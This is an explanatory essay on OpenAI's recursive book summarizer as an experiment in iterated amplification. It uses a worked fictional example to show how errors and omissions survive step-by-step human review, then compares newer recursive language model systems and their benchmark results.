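### How the book summarizer fits the idea

OpenAI presented its book summarizer as a test of ways to supervise AI on tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. In the general scheme that Wu and colleagues describe, a model can either request the answer to a simpler task or respond using the answers it already has. To write a report on climate change interventions, it might first request a list of the most promising ones, then request an assessment of how effective reducing food waste would be. It makes one request at a time, so later requests can depend on earlier answers.

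The summarizer is much simpler. Wu and colleagues call it a specific case of iterated amplification, with two differences. A fixed program decides how to split the task, so the model never chooses what to ask, and training starts with the leaves and works upward instead of using the whole tree from the start. They also left out distillation into a single model that could summarize a book directly, because that model would have needed a very large context window.

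Even this simple version was a big step up in difficulty, because Christiano's earlier experiments with amplification had used only simple algorithmic tasks.

A team member later described the project as mainly a first experiment in this kind of supervision, and thought in hindsight that the team should probably have started with more complicated ways of splitting the task.

### How can every step pass if the summary is false?

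OpenAI's labelers judged each summary only against the text the model received in that call. In the story of Ines, suppose the top call keeps Tomas's love life this time.

| Call | Input | Output | A labeler's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | "She's quick and quiet," Tomas told his sister Ines. "Nobody on this coast will catch her." | Tomas tells his sister Ines about the woman he loves. | A reasonable reading |
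| Merge | The leaf summary above, and another in which Ines burns the ledger | Tomas is in love. When the harbor ledger proves that he is a smuggler, his sister Ines burns it. | Accurate |
| Top | The merged summary above, and another covering the rest of the novel | Ines burns the harbor ledger because it proves that her brother Tomas, who is in love, is a smuggler. | Accurate |

Tomas was talking about his boat, and the novel has no such woman. The labeler who accepts the leaf summary makes an understandable mistake, and the other two verdicts are correct under the task's rules.

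OpenAI's published summary of *Romeo and Juliet* may contain a real example. In the summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it to kill himself. One of his lines about the poison, "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee," doesn't make clear who will drink it. If a leaf summary named the wrong victim, every merge that repeated the mistake would count as accurate.

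A merged summary can misstate the book even when each step that produced it looks accurate. If everything in the leaf summaries followed from the book, and everything in the merged summary followed from the leaf summaries, the merged summary would follow from the book too. But a passage may mean something different by itself than it does in the book, so a leaf summary can match its passage and still be wrong about the book. Labelers also accept summaries that are nearly right, and several small changes can add up to a large one.

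Even strict logic does not prevent omissions. Under the guidelines, labelers were supposed to penalize summaries that included trivial details. The glove that Ines drops is a trivial detail within chunk 2, so a careful labeler might prefer the leaf summary that omits it.

Training couldn't correct this either. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary separately and passed no reward from one call to another, so the model wasn't penalized for omitting the glove from a leaf summary, even if the omission later made the final summary wrong.

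The guidelines did provide one way to pass doubts upward, by putting them in square brackets, as in "[maybe]". A leaf summary could have described Tomas as "[maybe]" talking about a woman. But a merge step could not check whether he was, and experiments with repeated rewriting suggest that models often drop hedges within a step or two.

Wu and colleagues considered a different arrangement, in which the task at every level would be to summarize the original text, with the lower-level summaries serving only as an aid. Labelers could consult the book when those summaries were confusing or contradictory. They thought this might make errors accumulate less, especially if the model could also answer questions. They left it for later because their models had short context windows, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' work harder.

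### The case that the findings transfer

An amplification tree has many of the same limits. Each call returns a short answer, and no call has access to everything. A call also has to select what to include before anyone knows which details will matter elsewhere in the tree. The experiments with chains of game-playing agents suggest that this is a problem even when a short note has room for everything important.

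Asking questions can also spread an error downward. Suppose a call in the middle of the tree has wrongly accepted that Tomas is in love and asks, "What is the name of the woman Tomas loves?" The call that reads chunk 1 may reply that the passage doesn't name her. A labeler could check this reply against the passage and approve it, since the only woman the passage names is his sister. But the reply doesn't correct the false assumption, and the call that asked may treat the reply as confirmation.

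More capable reasoners would make fewer mistakes, but even Hugh couldn't detect an error that left no trace in the answers he received.

A person who could take in more at once would have less trouble with this. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls one of its two models of the overseer "high bandwidth oversight." But steps that cover more material are harder for someone else to check.

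### The case that they don't

Summarizing a book is an unusually demanding test because the writer of each summary doesn't know what the reader will need. Suppose a book contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts, all equally likely to matter, and a report has room for 100 of them. A reader who guesses when the report doesn't contain the answer will get 55% of questions right on average, whereas a writer who knew the question in advance could answer it in one word.

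OpenAI's experiment also supports this. Wu and colleagues got nearly three times as many answers from the tree when they put the question in every prompt. Even then, the tree clearly answered only 29 of 100 questions, but a substantial share of the questions seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied, so no method could have answered all of them. The calls also couldn't ask follow-up questions or return to the text, so this tree was still far more restricted than HCH.

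The drawback of amplification trees is that they need many model calls. A typical book takes about 224, and the whole tree has to run again for every new question. Thirty questions would take about 6,700 calls, whereas a model needs to write an ordinary summary only once.

Follow-up questions could recover a lost clue such as the glove. A call that reads "Corvin shows Ines a gray glove, and she confesses" can output the question of why a glove would make her confess, and other calls can then look for a glove earlier in the book. The call that reads chunk 2 would find that she dropped it after burning the ledger. In a book of 93 chunks, this search could take 93 calls, nearly as many as the 104 needed to summarize the book, unless a program first searched for the word "glove."

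Summarizing novels may also be harder to split up than many other tasks. Six of the 40 books in OpenAI's main test were nonfiction, and their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th in the labelers' ratings. If the order were random, six books would rank this well less than once in 40,000 tries. Splitting may do less harm to summaries of nonfiction because its chapters depend less on hidden connections. The model may also have already known some of the material, since one of the books is by Barack Obama, whose career it could have learned about in training. Wu and colleagues don't consider the ranking strong evidence, and it doesn't show which explanation is right.

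Researchers don't yet know how many real tasks people can split up this way. On this question, Wu and colleagues refer to the work of Ought, a research organization that studied factored cognition, in which people solve a problem together although each sees only a small part of it. Ought's early experiments were meant to improve the setup, which changed from week to week. At one point, Ought switched from splitting up the task to splitting up the evaluation of an answer. The early experiments therefore don't provide error rates to compare with those for book summaries.

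### Systems that can go back to the text

Some newer systems come closer to a full amplification tree. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes one in which the model's first call receives only basic information about a long text, such as its length and a short extract from the beginning. The full text stays outside the context window. The model writes programs to search it, cut it up and send pieces to further calls, each with its own instructions.

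Zhang and colleagues compared this with an agent that reads the material in order and summarizes it whenever the context window fills. They tested both on questions about code, with up to 4.2 million tokens per question, and on questions that require combining facts from a collection of 1,000 documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Method | Code | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
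| GPT-5 | Repeated summarizing | 58.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 | Recursive system, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5 | Recursive system, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 | Recursive system, up to two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | Recursive system, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Repeated summarizing | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Recursive system, no further calls | 66.0 | 46.0 |
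| Qwen3-Coder | Recursive system, one level of calls | 56.0 | 44.7 |

The recursive system did at least as well as repeated summarizing in every case. The GPT-5 comparison isn't entirely fair, because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries to save money. The Qwen results don't seem to have this problem, but the tests were small enough that either of the recursive system's leads with Qwen could be due to chance.

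Most of the improvement on the document questions appeared before the model could make further calls. For Qwen, allowing them lowered the code score by ten points and the document score by about one. So the results are stronger evidence for keeping the original text available than for delegating questions to other calls.

Delegation did help in another of the tests, which used texts of 32,000 tokens and 20 questions that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 with the whole text in its context window. The recursive system scored 43.9 without further calls, and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 with limits of one, two and three levels of calls. This shows that a deeper tree can be more accurate than a shallower one, but the test doesn't measure what summarizing loses, since the text fits in the window.

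One likely reason is that the program can store the answers from many calls and combine them exactly, without any model retelling them. In a book tree, the model rewords everything at each level. Labels and list entries are also much easier to combine exactly than explanations of why a character confessed to a crime.

There is also a theoretical argument that short contexts needn't limit a tree very much. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that if each call has a context of size *S*, a recursive model can solve any problem that takes up to exp(*O*(*S*)) steps of computation, so adding a fixed amount of context to each call multiplies the computation the tree can do. A model without recursion would need a single context of exponential length to solve the same problems.

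The proof shows what is possible if a model makes the right calls, but real models may not make them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how models can learn to work this way. In its setup, a call also returns only its answer to the call above it, so an error in that answer could still pass upward unnoticed.

### How much should the book results count?

The case against applying these results to amplification trees is stronger for omissions. Summarizing upward without a question is about the hardest way to keep a detail whose importance only appears later, and even OpenAI's fixed tree kept far more of the relevant details when its calls included the question. High omission rates in book summaries therefore don't establish an upper limit on how well HCH, or a realistic version of it, could do. They are better evidence about systems that do summarize upward,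 such as agents that repeatedly compress their own history.

False claims are a more serious problem for amplification, because a call will generate a question only if something in a summary looks wrong. A mention of a glove that makes someone confess would prompt a question, but the false claim that a young smuggler is in love would not.

A tree could check every claim, including the ones that look fine. For a summary with 24 claims about a book of 93 chunks, checking each claim against each chunk would take about 2,200 calls. Even that might not catch the mistake about Tomas, since chunk 1 seems to support the claim and chunk 2 mentions only a boat. To catch it, a single call would have to read both chunks together. Checking all 24 claims against each of the 4,278 possible pairs of chunks would take more than 100,000 calls. A practical tree therefore has to choose which claims to check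 and which passages to compare, and the reliability of its answer depends on those choices.
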